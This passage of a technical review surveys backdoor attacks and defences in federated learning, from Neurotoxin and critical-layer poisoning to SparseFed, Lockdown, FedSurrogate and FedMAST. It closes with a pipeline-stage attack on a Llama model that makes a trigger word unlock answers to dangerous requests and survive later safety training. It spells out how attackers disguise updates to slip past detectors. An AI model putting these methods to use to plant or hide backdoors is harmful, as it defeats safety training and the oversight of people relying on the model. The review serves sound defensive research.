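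The attack also made shorter triggers practical. When a single common word set off the insult, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 122. The ordinary backdoor probably faded quickly because honest users often type the word, the same reason the "like driving" backdoor of 2018 faded.

Two further measurements fit the explanation. When the server added a little noise to every weight, the lifespan of an ordinary backdoor fell from 17 rounds to 13, while Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added noise affects an ordinary backdoor less because honest updates already disturb the weights it uses. They also measured how sharply the backdoor's error rises when the weights change. On CIFAR-10, the curvature in the steepest direction was 899 after an ordinary attack and 210 after Neurotoxin, so the same disturbance should damage Neurotoxin's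 backdoor less.

The attacker's share of updates over the whole run understates its strength. In the weakest Reddit attack, it sent only 40 of 22,000 updates, but it sent them in consecutive rounds and supplied a tenth of the updates the server received in those rounds. If an attacker controlled 0.2% of the 8,000 participants and the server picked ten at random each round, it would send about one update every 50 rounds. An ordinary backdoor that lasts 11 to 18 rounds after a burst of 40 updates would hardly build up at that pace, and it's unclear whether one planted with Neurotoxin would.

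Spreading the same number of updates over twice as many rounds reduced Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 to 51 rounds and the ordinary attack's from 17 to 11. In a larger test with 100 participants per round, one attacker took part in each of 150 rounds. Neurotoxin then lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56 for the ordinary attack.

### Where avoiding busy weights helped little

The gain was small for film reviews, for handwritten letters and digits, and for GPT-2, a language model with about 120 million weights. Ordinary backdoors were already easy to insert into GPT-2 and lasted well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that backdoors are harder to erase from larger models. That may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate size, because the attack on GPT-2 began at the start of federated training, while the one on the smaller Reddit model began after 2,000 rounds.

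Neurotoxin seems to help most when honest data contradict the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it raised the lifespan of a backdoor on ordinary photographs from 116 to 279 rounds. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, such a backdoor lasted 943 rounds without Neurotoxin and 1,723 with it. Each honest participant there had fewer pictures relevant to the backdoor. For rare aircraft pictures on CIFAR-100, the backdoor faded so slowly, with or without Neurotoxin, that the researchers couldn't measure a lifespan.

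Even backdoors from ordinary attacks do not always fade quickly. Dao and colleagues let 10% of participants attack a Reddit model for 200 rounds using model replacement, and the backdoor's success rate stayed above 95% for the 200 rounds after they stopped. There were many attackers, and they multiplied their updates. The norm clipping in the Neurotoxin tests would have limited the size of those updates.

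Later attacks make backdoors last in other ways. *SPA* (2025) trains the model so that triggered inputs produce internal features like those of the target class. In a test without defences, three malicious participants attacked during a 100-round window, and the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards. Most of the older attacks in the comparison faded quickly. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) adjusts the trigger during training. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, with FLAME as the defence, its backdoor remained strong after the attackers left in round 400, while Neurotoxin's gradually declined. Avoiding the weights that honest participants change most was therefore apparently not the most effective way to make a backdoor last in that setting.

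A 50% threshold can also miss a backdoor that weakens without disappearing. *STAIN-FL* (2026), which studies attacks on federated surveillance systems, found that success rates above 40% fell quickly but lower ones persisted for hundreds of rounds. In the most persistent setting, the rate hadn't settled below 20% after 919 honest rounds. A rate that low may still be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger many times.

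### SparseFed: applying only the largest changes

A server can respond by refusing to change the quiet weights. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *SparseFed*, proposed a rule of this kind before Neurotoxin appeared, and Panda went on to co-lead the work on Neurotoxin. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It clips every update to a fixed length and averages them.
2. It adds the average to a memory of changes it has not yet applied.
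3. It applies only the $k$ largest entries of this total to the shared model.
4. It removes those entries from the memory and keeps the rest for later rounds.

Suppose a model has three weights, $k$ is 1, and the average update is (0.9, 0.2, −0.1). The server applies 0.9 to the first weight and stores the other two changes. If the next average is (0.1, 0.2, 0.1), adding the stored changes gives (0.1, 0.4, 0), so the server applies 0.4 to the second weight. The server therefore eventually applies small changes that recur, unless they cancel out.

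The rule needs clipping, and it failed completely in tests without it. An attacker whose update isn't clipped can enlarge it until its own coordinates are the largest. Clipping limits the length of the update, so the attacker has to concentrate that length on a few weights to get them into the top $k$, or compete with honest participants on the weights they are changing.

Panda and colleagues also bounded how far attackers can move the finished model. If the server applies changes at full size, the bound after $T$ rounds is

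$$R=T\,(1+wc)^{T}\,(\rho+2\gamma)$$

$\rho$ (rho) limits what the attackers add to the average each round, and $\gamma$ (gamma) limits how much of an update the server leaves out. The constant $c$ limits how strongly a difference between two models affects later training on any one weight. For ordinary averaging, $w$ is the total number of weights and $\gamma$ is zero. For SparseFed, $w$ is at most $2k$. With 6.6 million weights, $k=50{,}000$ and $c=1/100{,}000$, the factor in brackets falls from about 67 for ordinary averaging to 2 for SparseFed. But a bound that doubles every round soon becomes too large to be useful, so the formula is better for explaining the design than for guaranteeing that a real model is safe.

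In the main tests, about 2% to 3% of participants were malicious, and those picked in the same round sent identical updates. They tried to make the model mislabel a chosen set of images without adding a trigger to them. The table gives attack success rates under the four rules, all of which included clipping.

| Server's rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Clothing | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
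| Clipping alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 44.6% | 81.4% | 100% | training failed |
| Bulyan | 36.2% | 81.8% | 100% | training failed |
| SparseFed | 4.6% | 23% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

SparseFed did much better than the alternatives, although attacks against it succeeded 25.6% of the time in another CIFAR-10 test that appears to use the same numbers of participants and attackers. Even an attacker who knew in advance which weights the server would change gained very little.

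SparseFed loses more accuracy when $k$, the number of weights it changes per round, is smaller. Without an attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.0% with $k$ = 50,000, 83.2% with 5,000 and 79.8% with 1,000, compared with 90.0% for plain averaging and 88.0% for clipping alone. Panda and colleagues describe the loss as small, but they give $k$ as 1,000 for CIFAR-10 in one place and as 5,000 for most experiments in another. The low attack success rates may therefore come with a loss of about seven to ten percentage points relative to plain averaging.

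Under SparseFed, the server applies only the largest coordinates of the update, which are the ones a Neurotoxin attacker avoids. Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin against SparseFed on Reddit data. SparseFed weakened the attack without stopping it, and Neurotoxin's backdoor still lasted longer than an ordinary one.

This may be partly because the server stores the changes it leaves out of a round. If an attacker repeats a small malicious change to a weight that honest participants rarely alter, and their updates don't cancel it, the stored total grows until the server applies it. Neurotoxin chooses such weights, so its changes should accumulate unusually well. The test didn't examine this explanation.

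Unlike most detectors, SparseFed needs only the sum of the clipped updates, so it can work with secure aggregation if participants prove the length of their updates.

### Lockdown: each participant trains a subset

In *Lockdown* (2023), Huang, Hu and colleagues restrict participants during training and then remove weights that most participants did not need. They had first tried removing suspicious weights from a finished federated model. To reduce attack success to about 30%, they had to remove so many that accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points, because the weights carrying the backdoor looked too much like the others.

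Lockdown tries to keep them apart from the start:

1. Every participant begins with the same random quarter of the weights and trains only those.
2. After local training, it drops some weights with small values from its subset. Before training again, it adds the same number of weights that its own data would change most.
3. The server combines the changes to each weight and repeats this for many rounds.
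4. At the end, it sets to zero every weight that appears in fewer than a chosen number of participants' subsets.

The main tests had 40 participants, four of them malicious, and the server kept a weight only if at least 20 participants had it in their subsets. The server therefore removes any weight that only the four attackers use. The table shows the results on uneven data, with a fixed pattern as the trigger.

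| Data | Attack success, averaging | Attack success, Lockdown | Accuracy, averaging | Accuracy, Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 87.9% | 15.6% | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 3.4% | 88.8% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.8% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 63.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 96.5% | 3.1% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in many classes, Lockdown lowers the model's accuracy by 2.5 points, a fifth of its total. The loss is generally larger when participants' data are uneven. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.7 points when the data were evenly mixed and 3.7 when they were most uneven. Honest participants with different data need different weights, and the vote can remove weights that only a minority of them need. But Lockdown also shrinks the finished model and the traffic in each round to a quarter of their usual size.

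Neurotoxin should do badly against Lockdown, because an attacker who chooses weights that others don't use will lose the vote. Huang and colleagues measured a success rate of 2.6% on evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data and 1.8% on uneven data. However, their version of Neurotoxin avoided a quarter of the weights. On Reddit data, avoiding that many had cut the backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 4 for one set of sentences, and from 124 to 24 for another. The Lockdown test may therefore have used a weak form of the attack. It also measured success while the attackers were still taking part, so it doesn't show how well Lockdown removes a backdoor after they leave.

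Attackers can also do the opposite of Neurotoxin and put the backdoor into weights that everyone uses. When Huang and colleagues told the attackers which weights would survive Lockdown's vote, the backdoor reached 44.7% success on even data and 86.3% on uneven data, and Lockdown had no defense against it. Attackers would normally have to infer which weights survive from what they receive, which may be difficult. Such a backdoor should also fade sooner after the attackers leave, since honest participants keep training the same weights.

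In another attack, the attackers kept their initial subset despite the instruction to update it. The attack's success rate reached 63.5% on evenly distributed data and 86.3% on unevenly distributed data. Making participants change their subsets faster reduced the success rate to below 5%, but lowered accuracy by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

In a next-word model, Lockdown's subsets could also reveal which words a participant types, even if secure aggregation hides the values of the updates.

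### FL-PLAS: keeping the last layers private

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the model by layer instead of by individual weight. Participants share the earlier layers, which turn an image into a list of features. Each participant keeps its own classifier, the last layer or layers, which turn those features into a label. A malicious participant can train its classifier to connect a trigger with the wrong label, but it never sends that classifier to anyone.

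To test the idea, they trained one clean digit recogniser and one with a backdoor, split each into feature layers and a classifier, and recombined the parts. With the backdoored classifier, the backdoor worked on every triggered image, even when the feature layers were clean. With the clean classifier, the success rate was 10% with either set of feature layers, about what one would expect without a backdoor.

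The main experiments had 100 participants, 30 of them in each round. The table gives average success rates on the honest participants' models when 90% of participants were malicious.

| Backdoor | Plain averaging | FL-PLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern, digits | 100% | 10% |
| Fixed pattern, CIFAR-10 | 35% | 5% |
| Fixed pattern, CIFAR-100 | 49% | 1% |
| Green cars, CIFAR-10 | 46% | 0.4% |
| Rare aircraft pictures, CIFAR-10 | 84% | 47% |

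Few other defences work with so many attackers, because most depend on an honest majority. The 47% in the last row shows that keeping classifiers private doesn't stop every backdoor. Attackers still influence the features, and if they make an unusual plane produce the features of a truck, an honest classifier may label it a truck. *SPA* uses features similarly, so it would be a demanding test for FL-PLAS.

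With 90% malicious participants, accuracy under the fixed-pattern attack was 94% on digits (97% without an attack or defence), 76% on CIFAR-10 (79%) and 47% on CIFAR-100 (48%). Accuracy dropped more on digits than on CIFAR-100 partly because the digit network has only four layers and two of them stay private, so participants learn less from each other.

The backdoor's success also depends on which layers are shared. On CIFAR-10, sharing 12 layers of the network instead of 11 raised accuracy from 78.1% to 78.5%, but also raised the backdoor's success rate from 11% to 37%. One result doesn't fit this pattern: when the boundary between shared and unshared layers is at the classifier, no backdoor is listed in the table even for the attackers' own models.

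FL-PLAS also doesn't produce the single finished model that federated learning usually does. A new participant has to train its own classifier, which may never learn to recognise a class if the participant has few examples of it. This could suit hospitals that each want a model for their own patients, but it suits a phone keyboard less well. The last layer of a next-word model contains weights for every word in the vocabulary, and a phone has little data for training the weights of words its owner never types.

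Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not test Neurotoxin. That attack chooses weights by how much they recently changed, regardless of layer, so some of its changes would fall in layers that participants still share. *FedSurrogate*, which also works on whole layers, treats Neurotoxin as harder to detect than ordinary backdoors.

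## 2023–2026: backdoors confined to a few layers

Neurotoxin picks weights where a backdoor will last. Since 2023, other attacks have picked weights or layers so that the malicious update looks ordinary. If most of an update comes from honest training, a test applied to the whole update may miss the malicious part. To exploit this, the attacker needs to know which part of the model to change.

### Reversing the signs of unimportant weights

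Fang and Chen's 2023 attack edits weights that matter little to the main task. They treat a weight as unimportant if recent training has been moving it towards zero. In each layer, the attacker selects a small share of the least important weights, usually about 1%, and gives each one the sign that makes the next layer respond more strongly to the trigger.

Suppose two trigger pixels, each with a brightness of 1, feed a neuron through weights of 0.3 and −0.1, so the neuron receives 0.2 from the trigger. Reversing the sign of the second weight raises this to 0.4. When the attacker repeats this in every layer, the signal grows through the network. The attacker then trains on ordinary and triggered images, which connects the signal with the target label and makes the update look more like one from an honest client. The attacker also adjusts the trigger to strengthen the signal.

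In the main tests, 4 of 20 participants were malicious, the data were uneven, and the server picked participants at random. The attack got past the robust learning rate defense, which reversed about as many weights as it would have without an attack. Bulyan was harder to get past, and the attackers had to modify their attack for it. The table gives success rates against Bulyan after 100 rounds.

| Malicious participants out of 20 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
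|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 10.0% |
| 4 | 61.2% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 100% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 100% |

Bulyan is designed to tolerate at most four malicious participants out of 20, and the backdoor already worked with four. Even without an attack, Bulyan lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 61.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 37.8% to 28.9% on TinyImageNet.

However, the edited weights seem to explain only part of the attack's success. Fang and Chen tested the attack's components separately against CRFL with little noise. On CIFAR-10, training on triggered images alone reached 84.5% success after 100 rounds. Adding the sign changes raised this to 85.6%, and adding the adjusted trigger raised it to 98.8%. On TinyImageNet, the sign changes helped more, raising success after 50 rounds from 50.8% to 71.4%, but the adjusted trigger again added more. The 1% figure covers only the direct edit, since the training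 step also changes weights throughout the model.

### Swapping layers to find a backdoor

Zhuang and colleagues found backdoor-critical layers by swapping layers between a clean network and a backdoored copy of it. The attacker first replaces each backdoored layer with its clean version, one at a time, and ranks the layers by how far the attack success rate falls. Starting with the layer that caused the largest fall, the attacker then copies backdoored layers into the clean network until its success rate is close to the backdoored network's. The copied layers count as critical. Adding layers cumulatively matters because some layers carry a backdoor only together. For example, copying layer A alone might give 40% success and layer B alone 5%, while copying both might give 95%.

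The five-layer example shows that the backdoor sits in a single layer, apparently the first fully connected one, which links the image features to 128 neurons. By the dimensions that Zhuang and colleagues list, this layer would hold about 98% of the network's 1.2 million weights, so the example doesn't show that the backdoor needs only a small part of the model.

In the larger ResNet18, the test found between 4 and 10 critical layers out of 62, depending on how the attacker trained. The total of 62 counts each short list of biases as a separate layer, but the critical layers are always lists of weights. They tend to lie near the output, where layers are largest. In the standard ResNet18, three of the 62 layers hold 7.1 million of about 11 million weights, so a few layers can hold anywhere from a tiny share of the weights to most of them.

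Which layers are critical also depends on the trigger and the task. For small patterns pasted onto an image, ResNet18's last layer was critical every time. For a colour filter applied to the whole image, only three earlier layers were critical, and for a trigger that varied from image to image, 17 were. In BERT, a language model trained to classify sentences, the last layer was not critical. A server therefore can't rely on guarding the last layer, and FL-PLAS, which keeps the last layers private, might do badly against a colour filter.

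In a next-word model trained on Reddit posts, the only critical part was the encoder, which normally holds the word embeddings in such models. This fits the explanation Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave for why their 2018 backdoors lasted.

The word "critical" is somewhat too strong. Zhuang and colleagues write in their introduction that leaving out even one critical layer leads to a low success rate, but in a later test the attack's success rate stayed high when they randomly dropped 60% of the critical layers. The two claims may describe different situations, since a single swap gives the other layers no chance to adapt, while a federated attack lasts many rounds. Pratyush Maini and colleagues found in 2023 that the effects of mislabelled examples were not confined to particular layers, which is evidence against the general idea that the effects of unusual training examples are. Zhuang and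 colleagues suggest that memorising many unrelated examples requires more changes than linking one trigger to one label.

### Critical layers compared with random ones

The attack built on this test poisons only critical layers and fills the others with weights from clean training. The attackers use their own clean training to estimate whether the server would accept the update, and poison fewer layers if they expect it to be rejected.

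Zhuang and colleagues again used 100 participants and picked ten each round, always including exactly one attacker. On evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data, FLAME accepted 99% of the malicious ResNet18 updates but only 59% of the honest ones. This may be because the attackers produce the honest layers of a malicious update by averaging several honestly trained models, which removes much of the noise that separates one honest participant from another. The whole update can then lie closer to the centre than most honest updates, even with a few poisoned layers.

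The most useful control replaced the critical layers with the same number of randomly chosen non-critical ones. FLAME accepted nearly all the updates in both versions, so detection can't explain the difference in success.

| Network | Poisoned layers | Malicious updates accepted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Critical | 100% | 83.9% |
| VGG19 | Random | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18 | Critical | 100% | 89.9% |
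| ResNet18 | Random | 98.5% | 46.5% |

The choice of layers clearly matters on VGG19. On ResNet18, attacking random layers was about half as successful as attacking critical ones, so the backdoor can evidently use other parts of that network. The random-layer control matched the number of layers but not the number of weights. If the random choice included short lists of biases, it changed far fewer weights, which could explain part of the gap.

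Confining the backdoor to a few layers isn't always necessary. The researchers also tried an attack that changed the whole model but penalised distance from the shared model during training. Its best success rate under FLAME was 94.1%, slightly higher than that of the layer-based attack. Under Multi-Krum it reached only about 3%, while the layer-based attack reached 95%. Confinement seems to matter most against a server that measures distances.

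In these experiments, FLAME also kept an ordinary fixed-pattern attack below 8% on average on both large networks. It did much worse against such an attack in the tests by Dao and colleagues, so attackers may not always need to disguise their attacks.

### Where the attack fell short

The attack still worked when 2% of participants were malicious and sent one update every five rounds, but it failed at 1%, with one update every ten rounds. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that averaging cancels the backdoor when malicious updates are this infrequent.

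Results under FLTrust varied widely. The researchers gave the server 300 trusted images and ran each test five times on uneven data. The critical-layer attack had an average success rate of 65.4% on VGG19 and 71.5% on ResNet18, with standard deviations of 31.6 and 29.2 percentage points. The ordinary fixed-pattern attack did slightly better, at 67.3% and 75.8%, so poisoning only critical layers brought no advantage in these tests. A backdoor that doesn't depend on scaling can evidently get past FLTrust much of the time, unlike the scaled-up backdoors in the original FLTrust tests.

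The attack failed under Multi-Krum when the data was very uneven, but the model in those tests was hardly usable, with main-task accuracy below 40%. A variant designed for the robust learning rate defence reversed the signs of the critical layers' changes so that the server would reverse them back. Its success rate was about 66% on the small clothing network with uneven data, but less than 3% on VGG19 and ResNet18. On those larger networks, the original layer-based attack got past this defence without reversing the signs.

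Zhuang and colleagues also acknowledge that their attack doesn't combine well with strong scaling. Multiplying an update by a large factor makes even a few poisoned layers stand out, so the attacker can't plant a lasting backdoor by participating in a single round, the way model replacement did in 2018.

The attacker also has to repeat the swapping test during training. Under plain averaging on ResNet18, the backdoor's success rate was only 37.9% when the attacker reused the layers found in the first round, compared with about 95% when they repeated the test every round.

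### Later versions of the attack

*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Key Parameters* (2024) applies the swapping idea to single weights. The attacker ranks weights by how much they differ between a clean model and a backdoored one, swaps the highest-ranking ones, and adjusts the number according to the result. The paper reports success rates above 96.5%. *POLAR* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to choose the layers. It criticises the earlier attack by Zhuang and colleagues for treating layers as fixed and independent. This is only partly fair, since they could repeat their test in every round and did test layers in combination.

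*Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar et al., February 2026) addresses a weakness of swapping layers. A backdoored layer was trained alongside other backdoored layers, so it may fit badly into a clean network. The attacker therefore trains the swapped layers a little further while keeping the rest of the network unchanged.

The researchers used the same numbers of participants and attackers and reran the 2023 attack, a rare check by a separate group. FLAME accepted 57.0% of the 2023 attack's malicious updates on ResNet18 and 65.5% on VGG19, compared with 93.0% on both networks in the original tests with uneven data. The backdoor still worked, so it apparently does not depend on frequent acceptance. The table gives success rates for both attacks in the rerun.

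| Network and server's rule | 2023 attack | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, FLAME | 82.1% | 97.0% |
| ResNet18, Multi-Krum | 84.2% | 92.0% |
| VGG19, FLAME | 92.5% | 93.0% |
| VGG19, Multi-Krum | 56.8% | 88.1% |
| VGG19, FLTrust | 68.1% | 71.5% |

The improvement ranges from 0.5 to 31 percentage points. Foroughi and colleagues say these results come from the best run, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Their figures for two older attacks match the averages that Zhuang and colleagues had published, so they may be comparing their own best run with averages for those attacks. Main-task accuracy also varied a good deal. Under Multi-Krum it was 73.5% without an attack and 78.5% with one, and the backdoor is unlikely to have caused that gain.

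### Checking layers separately

Zhuang and colleagues tested an obvious defense, comparing participants' updates layer by layer. They modified Multi-Krum to choose the most typical updates for each layer separately. On evenly mixed data, their attack still succeeded on 87.3% of triggered images with ResNet18 and 94.8% with VGG19. On uneven data, the rates were 52.4% and 64.3%. In ResNet18, the poisoned last layer stood out clearly, but the poisoned convolutional layers (which detect image features) hardly differed from honest ones, and they carried the backdoor into the shared model.

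Later defences use directions as well as distances, or combine evidence from several layers. *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems* (2026) sorts suspicious participants' updates into two groups at each layer. It picks the honest group using a trusted reference and the participants' past behaviour, then judges participants by the share of layers in which they pass. The required share has to be high to catch an attacker who alters very few layers.

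*FedSurrogate*, from May 2026, first searches for the layers in which participants disagree most about direction. For layer $\ell$ and $N$ participants, it calculates

$$d_\ell=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos\left(u_i^\ell,u_j^\ell\right)\right)$$

Here $u_i^\ell$ is participant $i$'s update to layer $\ell$, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity. The formula averages the disagreement over all pairs of participants.

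Suppose three honest participants and one attacker send updates. In one layer, every pair of updates has a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) is 0.2. In another layer, the three honest pairs still have a similarity of 0.8, but the three pairs that include the attacker have a similarity of −0.4, or a distance of 1.4, which raises the average distance to 0.8. The second layer stands out, although the attacker's update may look ordinary as a whole.

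The defence then works as follows:

1. The server selects the five layers with the most disagreement and groups participants by their updates to those layers alone. It trusts the largest group, which should contain more than half of them.
2. It calculates a second score from a fixed set of middle and late layers and averages it over past rounds. It uses this score to remove doubtful participants from the trusted group and to readmit some of the suspects.
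3. For each remaining suspect, it replaces the five selected layers with those of the most similar trusted participant. It keeps the suspect's other layers but gives the resulting update only 30% of the normal weight.

The third step limits the harm from a mistake, because a wrongly rejected hospital still contributes through its other layers. The description of the second step is inconsistent, because a high score is described as a sign of honesty but counts as suspicious under the rules.

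The main tests had 20 participants, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round. Across four image datasets and three attacks, the backdoor worked on at most 2.1% of triggered images. The server wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of honest participants, compared with 31–32% for FLAME, the closest of the effective alternatives. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 87.7%, compared with 90.1% under plain averaging and 83.3% under FLAME.

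None of those three attacks is confined to particular layers. A separate experiment did test the attack by Zhuang and colleagues and two that the defence's designers built to imitate honest updates layer by layer. The second of those two poisons only a few layers.

| Data | Attack | Attack success | Honest participants flagged | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Critical layers | 1.1% | 16.4% | 84.7% |
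| CIFAR-10 | Imitation, all layers | 1.3% | 9.9% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Imitation, few layers | 2.5% | 3.1% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Critical layers | 0.2% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Imitation, all layers | 0.3% | 2.8% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Imitation, few layers | 0.2% | 1.2% | 66.5% |

The defence stopped the layer-based attack on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it flagged 16.4% of honest participants, or two to three of the 16 in each round. This is well above the 10% in the paper's headline claim. The results for the two imitating attacks are harder to judge because the paper doesn't report their success rates without a defence. These attacks may have failed partly because imitating honest updates weakened the backdoor.

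The defence also depends on a clear majority of honest participants. An ordinary attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded less than 2% of the time when up to 35% of participants were malicious, but its success rate rose to 15.3% at 40% and 74.9% at 45%.

### FedMAST: combining several kinds of evidence

An attacker who knows which property a server measures can usually keep it normal. Subramanian, Khan and Islam argued in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (September 2026) that suppressing one sign of a backdoor tends to make another more visible. For example, an attacker can keep the total length of its update normal while concentrating the change in late layers, but those layers then change more than usual.

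Their defence, FedMAST, calculates 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and how the change is spread over the layers. It examines some of them in pairs. If $z_a$ and $z_b$ measure how far two related features lie from the typical values in a round, the pair's score is

$$\sqrt{z_a^2+z_b^2}$$

Two features that each lie 2.5 units from typical give a score of 3.5, so a pair can look suspicious even if neither feature does alone. The server computes one score from such pairs, a second from all 22 features in the current round, and a third from a comparison with updates it accepted earlier. It normally rejects an update if at least two of the three are unusually high.

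FedMAST also keeps a running score for each participant, which measures whether the changes within a layer concentrate in one direction and adds up small deviations each time the participant appears. When this score was removed, the success rate of an attack that aligns its updates with honest ones in every layer rose from 1.2% to 24.1%, and the share of malicious updates that the server caught fell from 99.7% to 29.6%. If a round still looks suspicious after filtering, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the accepted updates instead of their average.

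Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST with 100 participants, ten of them picked per round, on uneven CIFAR-10 data. The attack by Zhuang and colleagues had a success rate of 1.0% under FedMAST over the last 100 rounds, compared with 100% under Multi-Krum. Subramanian and colleagues then adapted the attack to their own defence by weakening the changes in the critical layers and making the rest of the update less conspicuous. The table gives the adapted attack's average success rates over all 200 rounds.

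| Server's rule | Attack success | Malicious updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 99.7% | 56.2% |
| AlignIns | 99.5% | 42.2% |
| FLAME | 32.8% | 40.6% |
| FedMAST | 1.5% | 0% |

Unlike the two imitating attacks in the *FedSurrogate* tests, this attack was also tested without a defence, which shows that the adapted backdoor works. But the attacker knew only in general how FedMAST works and could not see the server's thresholds, record of earlier updates or accumulated scores for each participant. An attacker who trained directly against the score over time might do better, and Subramanian and colleagues leave that test for future work.

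In the main tests, the server also had a record of 50 earlier rounds without attacks. In a separate test without such a record, a different attack began in the first round. FedMAST let the malicious updates through in the first two rounds, when the backdoor's success rate was about 20%, and then rejected all 98 that followed. It's unclear whether a better-disguised attack could have distorted the record in those two rounds.

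Main-task accuracy was about 95%, surprisingly high for a network with 270,000 weights. The full-sized ResNet-18 in the *FedSurrogate* tests reached about 90% on the same photographs. This may be because training started from an already well-trained model, which would make the results harder to apply to training from scratch.

FedMAST wrongly rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack, and up to 29% when the data were more uneven. Five participants accounted for a third of the wrongful rejections but only 6.5% of honest appearances, and the server rejected 69% of their updates. In one test, the five worst-affected participants had data with labels about as varied as everyone else's, so an operator could not easily have predicted whom the defence would exclude.

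### What the server has to see

Both defences need each participant's update separately, so neither works with ordinary secure aggregation. Both also keep a record of each participant's past behaviour, so they need to recognise participants from one round to the next. An attacker who returned under new identities would escape that record, and Subramanian and colleagues did not test this.

A group of hospitals can meet these conditions more easily than a phone keyboard can. FedMAST can use its score over time to reject a participant only after that participant has appeared five times. In the Gboard run, the average phone took part 0.55 times. If the server picked phones at random, about one phone in 4,000 would have taken part five times or more, so the score that stopped the aligned attack would almost never apply.

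The published results for each defence come from the team that designed it. Subramanian and colleagues cite *FedSurrogate* but didn't include it in their comparison, and no other group seems to have tested either defence as of early December 2026. Independent tests could well lead to different conclusions, since two groups got very different results for BackdoorIndicator.

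## 2023–2026: participants who hold only one part of the model

Nearly all the attackers described so far could have changed any weight in the model, even if they chose to change only a few. When a model is too large for one machine or too slow to send over the internet, each participant may get only part of it to train. Researchers have studied backdoors in four such arrangements.

| Arrangement | What one participant trains | What it sends |
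|---|---|---|
| Pipeline stages | One block of consecutive layers | The block's outputs, for the next block to process |
| Fragment sharing | A fraction of the weights | That fraction |
| Vertical federated learning | Its own sub-network, on data fields that only it holds | The sub-network's outputs |
| Adapters | A small set of weights added to a frozen language model | The added weights |

When participants train fragments or adapters, several of them still train the same weights, so a server can average and compare their versions. In vertical learning, and in a pipeline with one machine per stage, each participant is the only one training its weights.

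### Sabotage by a pipeline stage

In a pipeline, text enters at the first stage, and each stage passes its activations, a long list of numbers, to the next. The last stage compares the model's prediction with the correct text. The stages then pass back gradients, which indicate how each stage's activations should have differed.

Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, showed that a malicious stage can ruin a model. They fine-tuned language models with about 350 million to 7 billion weights. In some training steps, a middle stage either reversed the signs of its activations or sent back random numbers instead of gradients. When the attacker interfered in 70% of steps, the perplexity of a 350-million-weight model on web text rose from 41 to almost 3,600 (higher perplexity means worse predictions). At 30%, the results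 were erratic, and some attacked models did better than unattacked ones, perhaps because the unattacked models had overfitted.

Averaging defences, which compare full updates, don't work in a single pipeline because no two machines compute the same thing. Lu and colleagues therefore had each stage keep a copy of the previous stage's layers, recompute that stage's outputs and raise an alarm if they don't match. Each stage gets the inputs for this check from the machine two stages back, so the previous stage can't lie about what it received. With interference in half of the steps, the check kept the same model's perplexity at 35, compared with 3,564 without it. However, the machines have to do much of the work twice.

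The study tested only sabotage, which is easier to notice than a backdoor.

### A backdoor from the second of four stages

In April 2026 Ersoy and colleagues published what they believe is the first backdoor attack on a pipeline. The attacker held the second of four stages and saw neither prompts nor answers. The participants were fine-tuning a Llama model with one billion weights on conversations about finance. The attacker wanted the finished model to answer dangerous questions, such as how to make malware, whenever the prompt ended with a trigger word.

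The attack works as follows:

1. Before the shared training begins, the attacker trains its own copy of the public model to give harmful answers when the trigger is present and safe ones otherwise. It changes only the layers that it will hold.
2. It subtracts the original weights of those layers from the new ones. The difference carries the backdoor.
3. During the shared training it does its normal work, but occasionally adds a small portion of this difference to its stage, until it has added all of it.

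One stage is enough to plant a backdoor because every answer passes through it. Suppose the attacker controls the second stage, and the later stages refuse a request if a certain activation from that stage is positive. A dangerous request makes the activation 2. The first stage outputs a 1 when the trigger word is present and a 0 when it isn't. If the attacker subtracts 3 times that number from the activation, the result is −1 with the trigger, so the model answers, and still 2 without it, so the model refuses. Real models spread such signals over many numbers, but the attacker doesn't need to know where they are. It trains its stage with the original versions of the other stages in place, so training finds a change that works with them.

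A separate safety classifier judged the answers. With the trigger, the attacked model gave unsafe answers to 94% of dangerous requests. Without an attack, the figure was 20%, possibly because fine-tuning on finance had itself weakened the model's safety training. Error on the finance task was almost the same with and without the attack.

After the researchers trained the finished model to respond safely to dangerous requests, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of them. The same safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker had instead added the whole difference at the start. That sudden change was also easy to notice. Gensyn, the company where Ersoy is based, reports in *Backdoor in the Middle* that it caused a huge spike in the model's error at the beginning of training.

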